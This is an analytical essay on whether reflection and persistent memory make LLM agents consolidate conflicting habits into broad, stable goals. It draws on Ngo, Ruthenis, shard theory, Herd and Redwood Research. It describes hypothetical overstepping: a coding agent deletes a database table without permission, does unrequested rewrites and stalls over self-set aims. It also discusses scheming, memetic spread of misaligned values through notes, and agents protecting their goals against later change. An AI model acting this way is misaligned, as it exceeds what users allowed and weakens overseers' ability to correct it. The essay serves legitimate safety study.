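# Does reflection turn an AI agent's inconsistent habits into a unified goal?

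## How an agent reflects on itself, and what coherence and goals mean here

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue any text it receives) to carry out tasks such as writing software or handling customers' requests. Some agents keep a written memory from one task to the next, and some also write down conclusions about their own past behavior and reread them later. People disagree about what this reflection does to an agent over months of work. Some argue that it pushes the agent to reconcile its contradictory habits into a few broad aims, making it more coherent and goal-directed. Others argue that language models' reflections are shallow, and that an agent's behavior keeps varying with context regardless of what it has written about itself.

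Heuristics are learned habits of acting a certain way in a certain kind of situation, with no single aim behind them. A model picks up many of them in training, and they may conflict. A conflict case is a situation in which two heuristics would lead to different actions. Consolidation is the replacement of several conflicting heuristics by fewer, broader aims that then govern what the model does. A stated aim is not enough to show consolidation, because any language model will write one out on request.

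### How an agent with fixed weights can change

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into two parts, the model and a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs the tools the model calls and keeps track of the work. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In most products the weights stay fixed after release, and the model by itself retains nothing between tasks. Anything that carries over must be stored outside the model, usually as text.

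Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write this as a formula. At each step the agent draws an action *a* from a probability distribution

π(*a* | *I*, *o*, *m*),

where *I* stands for its standing instructions, *o* for what it currently observes and *m* for whatever the harness has just fetched from the memory store. The function π depends on the weights and stays the same from Monday to Friday. The store grows, so *m* changes, and the same model facing the same bug can act differently.

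Writing down lessons from experience can greatly improve an agent's performance. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent 97 simulated banking requests, four times each. After every conversation, the agent wrote one rule saying what to do in which situation. If it had failed, it first saw the correct sequence of actions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% of conversations without this memory and 39.7% with it. The three researchers work for The Memory Company, whose product they were testing. Succeeding at tasks is different from having aims, and the rules the agent added were narrow and conditional, so they were more heuristics. However, the memory software also ran background processes that reconciled conflicting entries and derived more general ones from clusters of similar entries. An agent's memory can therefore become more general because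 of code its designer wrote, before the agent has reflected on anything.

Many agents have no such memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, lists five that treat every task as independent. In Cline and Gemini CLI, by contrast, the model writes its own persistent instructions.

### One cycle of reflection

The word "reflection" covers two largely unrelated activities. In-answer reflection is when a model rechecks or criticises its own reasoning within one task. Stored reflection is when an agent writes conclusions about its past conduct to memory and reads them in later tasks. Only stored reflection could build up across tasks.

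The classic design comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), which filled a small simulated town with characters run by an early version of ChatGPT. The harness logs each event a character perceives as a sentence with a time stamp, and the model rates the event's importance from 1 to 10. Cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8. The harness adds up the ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150. The characters reflected two or three times a day.

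Next the harness shows the model the 100 most recent records and asks for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer. For Klaus Mueller, one of the characters, a question was what topic he is passionate about. Each question becomes a search over the memory, which ranks records by

score = recency + importance + relevance,

with each term rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how close a record is in meaning to the question. Recency, before rescaling, shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the record, which leaves about 0.43 after a week. From the records that come out on top, the model infers five insights and cites the evidence for each, for example that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The harness files these insights among the ordinary records, with pointers to the evidence.

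Reflections affect an agent's choices when it reads them back. Klaus was asked to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with. With only raw records in memory, he picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he kept passing in the corridor. When he also had reflections, he picked Maria, who shares his interest in research.

Two details of this design bear on consolidation because, in principle, they favour a few broad statements over many particular ones. Reflections can draw on earlier reflections, so conclusions grow more abstract as they accumulate. And because recency is measured from a memory's last retrieval, a conclusion that the agent keeps using stays easy to retrieve, while an unused observation becomes harder to retrieve. The experiment measured how believable human judges found the characters, not whether the characters' choices became more consistent with one another.

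Current products use descendants of this scheme. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) traces the memory files of modern coding agents to the scheme's principle that the agent manages its own memory. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each session starts afresh and then loads up to 200 lines of notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a separate service called "dreaming", which runs on a schedule, looks for patterns across past sessions and writes a revised version of the memory, with or without human review. It can read up to 100 sessions at a time and leaves the old memory intact, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Because it looks for recurring mistakes, among other patterns, dreaming is close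 to stored reflection in the strict sense.

Training can also store an agent's conclusions in its weights. The usual technique is context distillation, and *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher works on a task *x* with a note *c* in its input, while the student works on *x* alone. Training adjusts the student until its probabilities for each next piece of text *y*, π(*y* | *x*), are close to the teacher's, π(*y* | *x*, *c*). If this succeeds, the model acts much as if the note were in its input, so deleting the note no longer removes what the model learned.

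Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, repeated such training over several rounds on experience from web research. Notes about particular cases helped in the first round, but the gains then faded until the model did worse than it had at the start. General principles lasted better, although performance still declined under some training methods. This slightly supports the consolidation view, since it suggests that training might preserve an agent's broad conclusions and lose its narrow ones. But the principles were about how to search the web, and being good at searching is very different from having a goal. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) finds that research and products currently favour memories, skills and other editable parts over changes to the weights, because people can inspect these parts and reverse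 changes to them.

### A coding agent with three habits

Suppose a coding agent works for months on one company's software. It has three heuristics: finish by the deadline, ask before irreversible changes, and leave the code cleaner than it was. Usually they don't conflict. Then one evening a release is due that requires deleting a database table, and the engineer responsible for the table has gone home. The agent deletes it. Two weeks later, in a similar situation, it waits for an answer and the release is late. Another time, a user wants a two-line patch to stop a crash, and the agent spends the afternoon restructuring the whole module. Later, a proper clean-up would require permanently erasing old logs, and the agent doesn't do it.

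When the agent reviews these episodes, it might write down a local exception, such as "in this project, ask before deleting tables". This settles what to do about tables but leaves the other conflicts between its habits unresolved, so the agent keeps the same habits, one of them now slightly more complicated.

Or it might write "I protect the long-term health of this codebase". This sentence covers all four episodes. Asking first prevents damage, cleaning up repairs it, and a deadline matters only to the extent that meeting it doesn't harm the code. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this step value systematization, which means coming to see earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. If the agent can edit its self-description, the text that states its values and character, the sentence might then appear at the start of every later session.

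The difference shows the next time a user wants a quick fix. The agent would now have an aim that it carries from task to task, beyond what any user asked for. It could treat that aim as a reason to argue, stall, or make the larger repair without telling the user. But "long-term health" can justify either deleting a dead table or keeping it, so the agent might also behave exactly as before, even though its file now states a broader aim.

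Anthropic's advice to users of Claude Code gives some support to that deflationary possibility. Anthropic recommends "Use 2-space indentation" over "Format code properly" because the model follows specific instructions more consistently. It lets users restrict a rule to certain files, which makes local exceptions possible. It also warns that if two rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. The advice is mostly about rules that people write, so it is indirect evidence about the conclusions an agent draws about itself. Still, an agent can evidently have contradictory instructions in its input without reconciling them.

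### Four properties that pass for consistency

When people say that an agent has become "more consistent", they may mean that its statements agree, that its choices cohere, that it pursues goals, or that its goals have stopped changing. Any of the first three can be true of an agent without the next one being true.

Statements agree when they do not contradict one another, but an agent whose statements agree may still make choices that conflict with those statements and with each other. For example, the coding agent may answer no all twenty times when asked in twenty different wordings whether it would delete a table without permission, yet still delete the table at ten to six.

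Coherence is the degree to which choices in different situations fit one set of preferences. Suppose an agent skips asking in order to meet a deadline, skips cleaning up in order to ask, and misses a deadline in order to clean up. It ranks deadlines above asking, asking above cleaning, and cleaning above deadlines, so no single ordering fits all three choices. A single broad aim could remove this cycle, but so could a local exception, because preferences may depend on circumstances. An agent that asks first whenever a table is at stake, and otherwise meets its deadlines, is coherent. Coherence can therefore increase without any consolidation. If every difference in circumstances counts, some set of preferences will fit any conduct, so an experimenter measuring coherence has to decide beforehand which differences matter.

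Goal-directedness is the tendency to choose whatever means bring about an outcome, including new means when the familiar ones fail. An agent can be coherent without being goal-directed. For example, an agent might always prefer the better-tested of two patches and never contradict itself across thousands of pairs. If the program that runs the tests broke, a goal-directed agent would repair it or find another way to check the patches, but this agent would report an error and stop.

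Reflective stability is the state in which further reflection no longer changes an agent's aims. An agent can pursue its goals persistently without being reflectively stable. Suppose the coding agent is told to get a failing set of tests to pass by Friday. It installs missing packages, rewrites configuration files, and tries another approach when one is blocked. On Saturday it reviews the week, decides that passing tests was a poor target, and writes down "reliable software" instead. A month later it replaces that with "whatever users need". Each aim directs its conduct only until the next review. A memory file that has stopped changing would be weak evidence of stability, since the agent may have stopped reviewing its aims, or its reviews may have no influence on what it pursues.

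How long an agent can stay on a task is separate from whether it has an aim that outlasts the task. *Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes an agent that works for days on one supplied objective and then terminates from one whose internal state survives the end of the task and shapes what it does next. An agent of the first kind can still be very determined. Anthropic assessed several incidents in cybersecurity tests and found that its models had taken misaligned actions, some of them offensive, but had never deviated from trying to solve the exercises they had been given, which is goal-directed behavior with no sign of a standing aim.

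### Why the answer matters for scheming

Scheming is the covert pursuit of an agent's own aims, and it requires aims that outlast a task, because an agent whose goal ends with the task has little to gain by hiding anything for later. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a talk on work at the evaluation group Apollo Research, Meinke lists having a goal at all as the first requirement. Developers rely on the absence of such goals. In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave its belief that the model has no dangerous coherent goals as one reason for reassurance. However, tests before release examine an agent that has not yet accumulated months of memory. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, describes how an AI that schemes rarely or never at first could become a consistent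 schemer. One instance writes a note that favours some long-term end, later instances read it and add to it, and influence-seeking values spread best because they supply a motive for writing more such notes. A footnote in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* speculates that more capable models might also arrive at ambitious misaligned goals by reflecting on what they want to achieve. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that misalignment would spread through notes, because selection among written memories is milder than selection by reward in training. On this view, an AI that left training without power-seeking values would be very unlikely to acquire them at work. That objection is weaker if reflection itself builds broad aims out of harmless habits, because those aims would not need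 a power-seeking value to start from. A clean test result at release would then be less and less informative about the agent's later behaviour.

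## The case that agents replace many values with fewer, broader ones

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent could come to treat its earlier values as special cases of broader ones, so that broad aims form out of harmless habits. Ngo defines a value as a concept that the agent finds desirable for its own sake, such as freedom or respect. A goal is an outcome that puts a value into practice, such as a successful career, and a strategy is a means that the agent drops once it stops working. Ngo admits that the boundaries between these are blurry. The coding agent's three heuristics may be none of these, since the agent might clean up code without caring about clean code. But the argument can start from heuristics if the agent can notice what they tend to bring about and generalize from that.

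The analogy for this process is scientific progress. Newtonian mechanics became a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory explained most animal behavior in terms of traits that increase genetic fitness. In both cases a simpler idea covered the old ones and answered questions they had left open. Neural networks may do something similar on a small scale in a phenomenon called grokking, and Ngo's shortest summary of value systematization is "grokking values". In grokking, a network stops improving on its training examples, yet further training makes it much better at examples it has never seen. The standard explanation is that training favors simple solutions, which generalize well.

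Values differ from beliefs in one important respect. A scientist trades simplicity against fit with the data. An agent that revises its values has no data to fit, only the values and goals it already has, and Ngo calls the pull towards keeping those conservatism. He gives no formula, but the trade-off has roughly the following shape. If *V* is the agent's present set of values, it moves to whichever set *W* makes

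C(*W*) + λ · D(*W*, *V*)

smallest, where C measures how complicated *W* is, D measures how far *W* departs from *V*, and λ is the weight the agent gives to conservatism. With a large λ the agent hardly changes. With a small λ it adopts something very simple and accepts the consequences. Nothing outside the agent fixes λ. A physicist who oversimplifies gets the planets wrong, but an agent that oversimplifies its values gets no such warning, except from whatever is left of the old values.

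Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest human example. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. This goal covers many of the original intuitions and gives clear answers in cases they didn't settle. But most people find some of its implications hard to accept, so it appeals mostly to those who care far more about simplicity than about preserving their existing values. Other cases require giving up less. Someone who cares about the people around them may come to care about a much wider circle while keeping most of the original concern. Someone who objects to many particular harms to nature may become an environmentalist.

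Ngo warns against relying too much on these cases. People seem to have the strongest urge to systematize in morality, and hardly anyone derives their taste in food from a principle. One commenter on *Value systematization* thinks even the moral urge may be found mainly in modern, educated Westerners, and cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Haidt told people stories about harmless taboo violations, such as a family eating its dog, and asked why the act was wrong. Students at the University of Pennsylvania justified their answers smoothly, while working-class adults a few blocks away often paused and stared at him. If people learn to systematize from their schooling, we can't assume that every reflective mind will do it. Language models are trained on a lot of educated people's writing, so they may well have picked up the habit of offering principles, whether or not they act on them.

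For AI, Ngo starts from assistants like ChatGPT, which already have to balance things like obedience, brevity and kindness. He expects more general systems to learn a mixture of values early in training. The mixture would include values that users approve of, such as honesty, values they approve of only in some contexts, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, and values they dislike but sometimes reward by mistake, such as stockpiling resources. Ngo expects broadly acceptable behavior at this stage, because extreme misbehavior would conflict with many of these values at once.

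The values could become dangerous when they merge. Curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling might become "gaining power over the world". Developing emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might become "gaining influence over humans". But obedience and human morality could also merge into doing what a human would have wanted in some idealized setting, which sounds fairly good. Ngo worries that systematization is hard to predict or detect, though he doesn't think it is bad in itself. He also worries that it might begin only after training, when an AI meets unfamiliar situations, much as a politician might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

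Another commenter finds it more plausible that an AI would seek power only as a means to other goals, as political movements do. Ngo replies that an AI's final aims will probably resemble what its training rewarded, which will probably include curiosity and gathering resources. That seems reasonable, but for a coding agent, "resources" means things like permissions and test servers, and it would have to generalize a lot to go from seeking those to seeking resources in the wider world.

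### Simplification by training and by reasoning

Ngo describes two ways values could become systematic, only one of which is open to an agent whose weights are fixed. The other is training, where the simplification comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. Gradient descent has a well-known bias towards simple solutions, and developers usually strengthen it with techniques such as weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights towards zero. The small steps also provide some conservatism. Ngo doesn't claim to have a good measure of the pull towards simplicity or towards conservatism. The distance between old and new weights, for instance, is a poor measure of conservatism because a network might keep most of its goals but change which are ends and which are means.

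In the reasoning route, the model takes an active part. It might think through how to trade off two goals in a new situation, and training then copies those thoughts into its weights. Or it might work out which new values would best unify its current ones, intending training to preserve the answer. Ngo classifies the second case as gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately steers its own training.

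Stored reflection could supply the reasoning route more easily than Ngo had in mind. An agent that reviews its conduct and writes "I protect the long-term health of this codebase" doesn't need to influence any training, because the harness will put the sentence back into its input next time. But stored reflection can't supply the simplicity bias of gradient descent. Any pull towards simplicity has to come from the model's existing habits of thought or from the memory software. For example, Claude Code limits the notes it loads to 200 lines, but this pull is weak because 200 lines can hold many exceptions. If developers later train the model on its own notes by context distillation, the reasoning route and the simplicity bias operate together.

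Ngo mentions that a model rewarded for accurately describing its intentions before it carries out a task may learn to favor intentions that it can describe and justify quickly. That preference would probably carry over to an agent's notes about itself, which would tend to be short and general.

*Value Formation*, a theoretical model of how an agent's values develop, describes an agent with a stock of heuristics and a general-purpose planner. The planner can't read the heuristics directly, because they are only tendencies to act, so it has to infer them. It observes when each one activates and which ones suppress each other, and it imagines situations to see which actions the heuristics would prompt. From this it works out what outcome each heuristic tends to bring about, such as winning at chess, and compiles these outcomes into one objective. A unified objective is more practical because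 running through a long list of habits takes time, contradictory habits undo each other's effects, and an explicit goal can still guide the agent in an environment where none of the old habits apply.

A coding agent that rereads its own logs is doing something like this inference, but it is more doubtful that it also does the compiling. In *Value Formation*, a selection process such as gradient descent shapes the agent throughout and may directly favor agents that unify their goals. No such process acts on a coding agent whose weights stay fixed while it works.

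One commenter on *Value systematization* accepts Ngo's account as a description of training but rejects it as a description of self-reflection. Ngo answers that it describes well how people's values change when they reflect, and asks why AIs should be different. The commenter replies that an AI that suddenly became able to modify itself might follow idiosyncratic considerations, without human-like guardrails. This objection weakens the consolidation view's reason for expecting reflection to make an agent's aims broader rather than merely odd, though it gives no reason to think that reflection would leave those aims unchanged.

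### Values that become narrower, and limits on simplicity

The opposite process is value concretization, in which an agent's values become more specific. In Ngo's example, an AI learns to value acquiring resources and then gets further training in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money now earns as much reward as valuing resources, so if money is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. Something similar happens when people set out to do good in general and gradually come to care about one particular cause.

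Concretization can also complete the simplification that systematization began. Once an AI has merged all but one of its values, the unmerged one looks disproportionately complicated, and dropping it makes the whole set considerably simpler. Ngo also sees a hopeful side to concretization. If a misaligned aim hardly ever affects what an AI does, it might be simpler for the AI to lose that aim and care about human values directly.

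The coding agent works on one company's software all year, so its aims could easily become narrower. Ngo's mechanism involves further training, but memory could have a similar effect. The town simulation in *Generative Agents* made recently retrieved records easier to find again. Under that rule, a note about this repository's tests would stay easy to find because it matches the work every day, while a note about good software in general might become harder to find.

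Ngo doubts that agents would simplify their values completely, even where they are moving in that direction. A well-known worst case in AI safety is an AI whose only aim is to maximize some type of tiny molecular squiggle. Such an AI would have started with aims much closer to its training tasks, and squiggles would be alien and undesirable by the standards of those aims. If it were anywhere near as conservative about its values as people are, it would hesitate to change them so radically. Ngo expects early general AIs to be more conservative than people, because brains face tighter limits on size and data and so need to simplify more.

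He also questions whether squiggles are the simplest thing to value. Simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. Even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "maximizing intelligence" could be about as simple for it as any value about molecules, and "maximizing human flourishing" might be only slightly less simple. A simple value may also require very complicated plans, so the agent as a whole might not become simpler.

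### Why give up X, Y and Z for W?

Thane Ruthenis, who had once proposed a nearly identical model and then abandoned it, objected in the comments on *Value systematization*. Ruthenis argued that we expect minds to systematize because people do it when they use their full powers of explicit reasoning to do moral philosophy. Blind processes like evolution or gradient descent have little to do with it, so explanations based on how networks learn are irrelevant, and the remaining possibility is that the mind itself wants to systematize. This objection may weaken the argument that training leads to systematization, but it doesn't affect the argument that stored reflections do, because writing reflections is explicit reasoning.

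Suppose an agent values X, Y and Z for themselves, and some simpler value W would generate all three. Ruthenis sees no reason for the agent to rewrite itself to care about W. If W really does generate X, Y and Z, the switch changes nothing, and if W sometimes recommends something different, the agent would be choosing to act against what it cares about. At most, the agent would use W as a shortcut when it had to plan quickly, and would check from time to time that this still served X, Y and Z. The agent would therefore systematize its values only if it had a separate drive to do so. That drive would have to be a value in its own right, strong enough to override coalitions of other values, and Ruthenis asks why an agent would have one.

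Ruthenis thinks that what looks like systematization is usually just planning at a larger scale. Let *x* be a detailed description of the world and *e* a coarser one that many different *x* would fit. If *u*(*x*) is how much the agent values the detailed state, it can value the coarse one by averaging over the details:

*u*′(*e*) = E[*u*(*x*) | *e*].

An agent that loves Alice and Bob and plans at the level of whole countries will want a stronger economy, because Alice and Bob will probably do better in one. Its *u* hasn't changed, though it may seem to have acquired a broad concern for humanity. The agent would still oppose a policy that enriched the country but ruined Alice. People do sometimes start caring about the economy for its own sake, which Ruthenis attributes to forgetting which value was the original and which was the shortcut.

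Ngo agrees that W would remain a shortcut for an agent with a perfect model of the world. Real agents don't have one, and their old values change when they adopt new ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed with their theology, that organisms fit their environments well. Evolutionary theory changed that idea rather than just summarizing it. Similarly, someone with two conflicting moral rules has no procedure for handling the conflict, and may not even have a definite answer to what counts as lying. A broader principle supplies a procedure. So an agent can keep X, Y and Z and leave many cases undecided, or adopt W and accept that X, Y and Z may change a great deal. Ngo thinks it reasonable to assume that highly capable minds will have ways of finding and correcting the parts of their thinking that "don't make sense".

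Ruthenis then imagines someone who wants one particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute, and asks why learning what the machine does should change that. Ngo replies that it might. If the gear constantly repairs itself with new atoms, it becomes unclear what counts as "this gear", whereas "the gear that moves the piston" remains easy to define, and the person may end up caring about that. Ruthenis calls this discovering what one valued all along. It is hard to think of an observation that would show whether the value changed or was discovered, but the distinction matters little for predicting what an agent will do, because either way it now acts for the sake of the piston.

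The replies about conflict weaken the argument more. Ruthenis points out that when two rules clash, people who live by rules hesitate and then pick one. One can model this by giving every action a score under each rule and choosing the action with the highest total, *u*₁ + *u*₂. Ngo objects that this moves the vagueness into the scores, and that clashes are where small differences between scores change the answer. He is right about that, but an agent can act on arbitrary scores as easily as on principled ones. Another commenter asks what "don't make sense" means here, and why an agent shouldn't follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment, as people do all the time. A language model could easily work this way, following whichever heuristic the current input favored. The agent would then delete the table one evening and wait for permission two weeks later.

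Another commenter proposes settling conflicts case by case, with rules such as "in this situation, X wins over Y". On this view, moral judgment is a skill like chess. Beginners learn maxims about what each piece is worth, and experts learn so many exceptions that they give the maxims little weight. Someone replied that chess has one overriding aim, to win. But the rules of chess supply that aim, and nothing comparable defines the ultimate purpose of a coding agent's three habits.

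In the trade-off formula, an exception adds a little to C, the complexity of the agent's values, and almost nothing to D, the departure from its earlier values. A broad aim keeps C low but may make D large. So a broad aim should become the better solution only when conflicts are so many and so varied that the list of exceptions is unmanageable.

### What is left of the argument for a coding agent

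Ruthenis is right that, logically, an agent has no reason to replace its values with a tidy summary of them just because the summary exists. By the end of the exchange, Ngo's position is conditional. He holds that agents will systematize insofar as they value simplicity, or insofar as their concepts are incomplete and they value having well-defined preferences over a wide range of situations. Both conditions require the agent to already like order, which is the drive Ruthenis was asking about. Ngo believes that most agents strongly prefer simplicity. Ruthenis doubts that this preference is strong even in people, and adds that the simplest values would be no values at all. So the argument gives us reason to expect consolidation only in agents that have this preference strongly enough, and we can't learn whether language models do by arguing about agents in general.

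Robin Hanson's bioethics paper *Why Health is not Special* suggests one case where an agent would have good reason to trade X, Y and Z for W. It compares moral principles to curves drawn through data points. The more error we expect in the data, the simpler the curve we should prefer. Similarly, an agent that regards its habits as unreliable signs of something else should be willing to drop a habit once it better understands what that something is. The coding agent might well regard its habits this way, since it never chose them and they have caused trouble.

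But an agent trained to be useful would naturally read its habits as signs of what the company wants. That aim is broad, but it ties the agent more closely to its users, much like the more benign mergers on Ngo's list. To arrive at an aim of its own, the agent would have to read the same habits as evidence about its own character, as it does when it writes "I protect the long-term health of this codebase". Much may therefore depend on whether the harness prompts the agent to reflect on what the company needed last month or on what the agent itself values.

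After only four episodes, the agent has little reason to prefer the broad sentence. It could write "ask before deleting anything permanently, otherwise meet the deadline, and keep small fixes small". This rule handles all four cases and makes the agent's choice in the next one fairly predictable. The broad sentence lacks the advantage that Ngo claims for broad values, because it doesn't settle whether to erase the old logs. After a year of conflicts over databases, billing, security and demands from several teams, the list of exceptions would be long and would still not cover the next unexpected case. Ngo's argument is much more convincing for an agent with that history, provided that its broad aim settles cases.

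The agent would also have to act on the aim it had written. One commenter on *Value systematization* calls a written statement of one's values a map and says that the values themselves remain unchanged underneath. Another, posting as Jan, suspects that many self-described hardcore utilitarians have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with the rest of them. A possible reason, given by tsvibt (2025) in *Ah Motiva 2*, is that a human value is not a single concept or plan and is spread across so much of the mind that a person can't simply swap it for another.

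Psychologists have found some support for both sides. Cushman and Greene (2011) describe experiments in which people couldn't find a principle to explain why incest is wrong but went on condemning it. They also point to evidence that people's moral justifications are sometimes more considered than those experiments suggested. A coding agent has one advantage over a human utilitarian because the harness can show the agent its principles at the start of every session.

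### Shards that bargain

Shard theory describes values differently, as a collection of shards, which are influences on behavior that become active in certain contexts. AXRP (2023), an interview podcast on AI safety, presents the theory as a perspective on alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. In both, shards form because reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it in particular circumstances. When several shards are active at once, each pushes the agent toward some plans over others, and the agent's behavior depends on how they balance out.

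Shard theorists describe this as bargaining or negotiation, which makes shards sound smarter than the theorists think they are. Ngo, writing as ricraz, quotes an estimate from the original account of shard theory that most shards are optimizers only "to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is an optimizer".

The coding agent's tendency to meet deadlines would be strong on the night of a release, and its tendency to ask first would be strong when a database table is about to be deleted. Its behavior would vary with the context, possibly indefinitely, without any broad aim emerging. Some people find this reassuring because an agent's decent tendencies would keep some influence over what it does.

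Ngo is sympathetic to the shard view and thinks it is broadly consistent with his own, but he notes that bargaining can leave some shards with almost no power. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only as a means, and start lying whenever it is useful. He is therefore skeptical of arguments that appeal to shards to show that AI risk is very unlikely. In the coding agent, the habits of meeting deadlines and cleaning up code could both come to serve the long-term health of the codebase. Asking first would then matter only when it served that aim, and an agent that felt sure a table was no longer used would stop asking. Ngo also sees a gradual spectrum from heuristic to agent, along which ordinary moral concerns can combine into something that pursues consequences single-mindedly.

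ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of human learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences. Stored reflection is one such influence, because a sentence loaded at the start of every session is present in every context, whichever shards are active. An agent that reflects may therefore fit shard theory less well than one that doesn't.

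In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo moved closer to the shard theorists. He now treats systematizing as one goal among several, which has to bargain with the more particular goals it would simplify. Those goals can resist extreme simplification if they have enough bargaining power. This account assumes the drive that Ruthenis asked about and doesn't specify how strong it is. It also gives conservatism a stronger basis, because an agent that changes its goals will never want to change them back, and so has good reason to protect the ones it has.

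An agent can't completely protect its goals, however, because its concepts will change as it learns. A medieval believer whose highest goal is to get into heaven, and who then concludes that there are no souls, has to discard the goal or adapt it. On this account, an agent's eventual aims depend heavily on where it started, because even a crude early goal may gain lasting influence before other goals become more sophisticated.

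Ngo calls all of this speculative, and two of his assumptions look different for an agent that keeps notes. He assumes that bargaining between goals can affect how those goals develop, although gradient descent would normally change a network without its consent. He suggests rather exotic ways around this, such as an AI choosing its own training data or persuading people to train it differently. A coding agent that can edit its self-description has a much simpler way to influence what it becomes.

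Ngo also assumes that an agent's goals can make binding agreements with one another over time, but grants that later versions of the agent might be under great pressure to break earlier versions' badly made promises. An agent can easily record such promises in its notes, but that doesn't make them binding. The coding agent could write "always ask before deleting, whatever else I decide", and unless someone has locked the file, it could remove that line the first time the rule was inconvenient.

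## The case that capable agents will question and settle their own goals

Ngo's argument needs an agent that already likes order. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who spent about 23 years modeling human thought with neural networks, gives agents a more practical reason to examine their aims. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), he argues that an agent can't finish long jobs without keeping track of what it is trying to achieve, and that this habit will eventually lead it to ask what its own goals are. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of thinking that people can.) His example is an imagined future version of Anthropic's Claude with a modest long-term memory. He assumes that its training went well, so it starts out helpful and honest, with no hidden agenda. The argument then runs roughly like this:

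1. Long tasks train an agent to ask what each subgoal is for.
2. Nothing sharply separates the user's request from the subgoals beneath it, so sooner or later the agent asks what the request is for.
3. The agent has no ready answer, because its top-level goals are only implicit in its weights.
4. Many answers are plausible, and some would lead to behavior that its developers never intended.
5. An agent with memory can keep whichever answer it reaches.

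Herd describes his own position as "a definite maybe".

### From subgoals to the user's request

Suppose the coding agent is deleting unused functions to speed up the build, so that the release goes out on time, which an engineer asked for. Asking why at each step is useful because the agent can drop the clean-up if the release has already slipped. When it reaches the engineer's request, it will usually hand over the work, but it could also ask why it does what engineers ask. Herd grants that handing over the work is the natural outcome to expect, but he doesn't think we can assume it will always happen.

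Herd thinks an agent has reason to question even its highest goal, because misunderstanding a goal gets in the way of achieving it, and any goal stored in a network's weights will be somewhat vague. For example, an agent that has to keep the tests passing does better if it works out that the engineer wants software that runs. Herd agrees that changing a goal doesn't help to achieve it, since an agent sent to fetch coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. But he expects clarification to seem worthwhile to the agent, even for whatever makes it follow requests in the first place.

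This step is weaker than the last. If the agent misreads a request, the engineer complains or the tests fail, so training can reward it for reading requests carefully. There is no comparable feedback when it misreads its own top-level goal, so training gives it no direct reason to ask about that goal. It would have to carry over the habit of asking from its ordinary work.

Some evidence also suggests that models treat the request differently from other text. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looked inside language models for a state that works like a goal. It found that the models maintain a goal by frequently rereading the task text, tracking their progress and selecting the next operation. Philosophical accounts differ on whether this is too piecemeal to count as having a goal. Either way, the request has a special role in the computation. But the request is a piece of text, and the harness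 can put other text beside it. "I protect the long-term health of this codebase" could acquire a similar role if the model began to read it as part of the task.

Herd lists several conclusions the agent might reach about its goals. Some are harmless, such as that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful and honest in the way its creators intended. But it might also decide that "helpfulness" just means following whatever suggestions appear earlier in its input, whether or not they come from humans, or that preventing harm outweighs everything else and requires forcing people to be safe. In a case close to consolidation, the agent notices that its habits imply different goals in different contexts and tries to integrate them. In a nearly opposite case, it finds that it has countless small goals, such as talking about pivot tables when the user does. So the argument gives more reason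 to expect that an agent will form some view of its goals than that this view will be a broad one.

Herd thinks an agent is likely to reach an unintended conclusion about its goals because so many are available. He counts only the plausible goals that would produce the behavior we see in current models, and considers the full range of conceivable goals irrelevant. He suspects the intended goal isn't more likely than all the others combined, though he calls this estimate incredibly inexact. I would give the count little weight, since a long list of remote possibilities can look more probable than it is.

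Herd's comparison with people is more persuasive. A kind ten-year-old usually becomes a kind adult, which he attributes partly to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working whatever the child concludes about ethics. Language models don't have these mechanisms. Their values are closer to habits, so a model could fully understand kindness and still decide that kindness was never its real goal.

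### How aims could suddenly become fixed

Herd also thinks an agent's goals might change from a "liquid" state, in which it takes on whatever goal a user suggests, to a "solid" one, in which it has explicit beliefs about its priorities and resists changing them. He calls this a phase shift into reflective stability. He isn't sure the metaphor helps and says his treatment is cursory.

The argument starts with competition between goals. An agent that wants to make paperclips and collect stamps can't put maximum effort into both, so it has to decide which comes first. Goals also compete over time, because a later version of the agent may drop one of them. Once the agent notices that this threatens everything it is trying to achieve, it has an immediate reason to work out which goals matter most and stop less important ones from overwriting them. The protection only needs to be approximate, and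 Herd thinks an agent could manage that if it understood its own mind a little and had enough memory to influence its future self.

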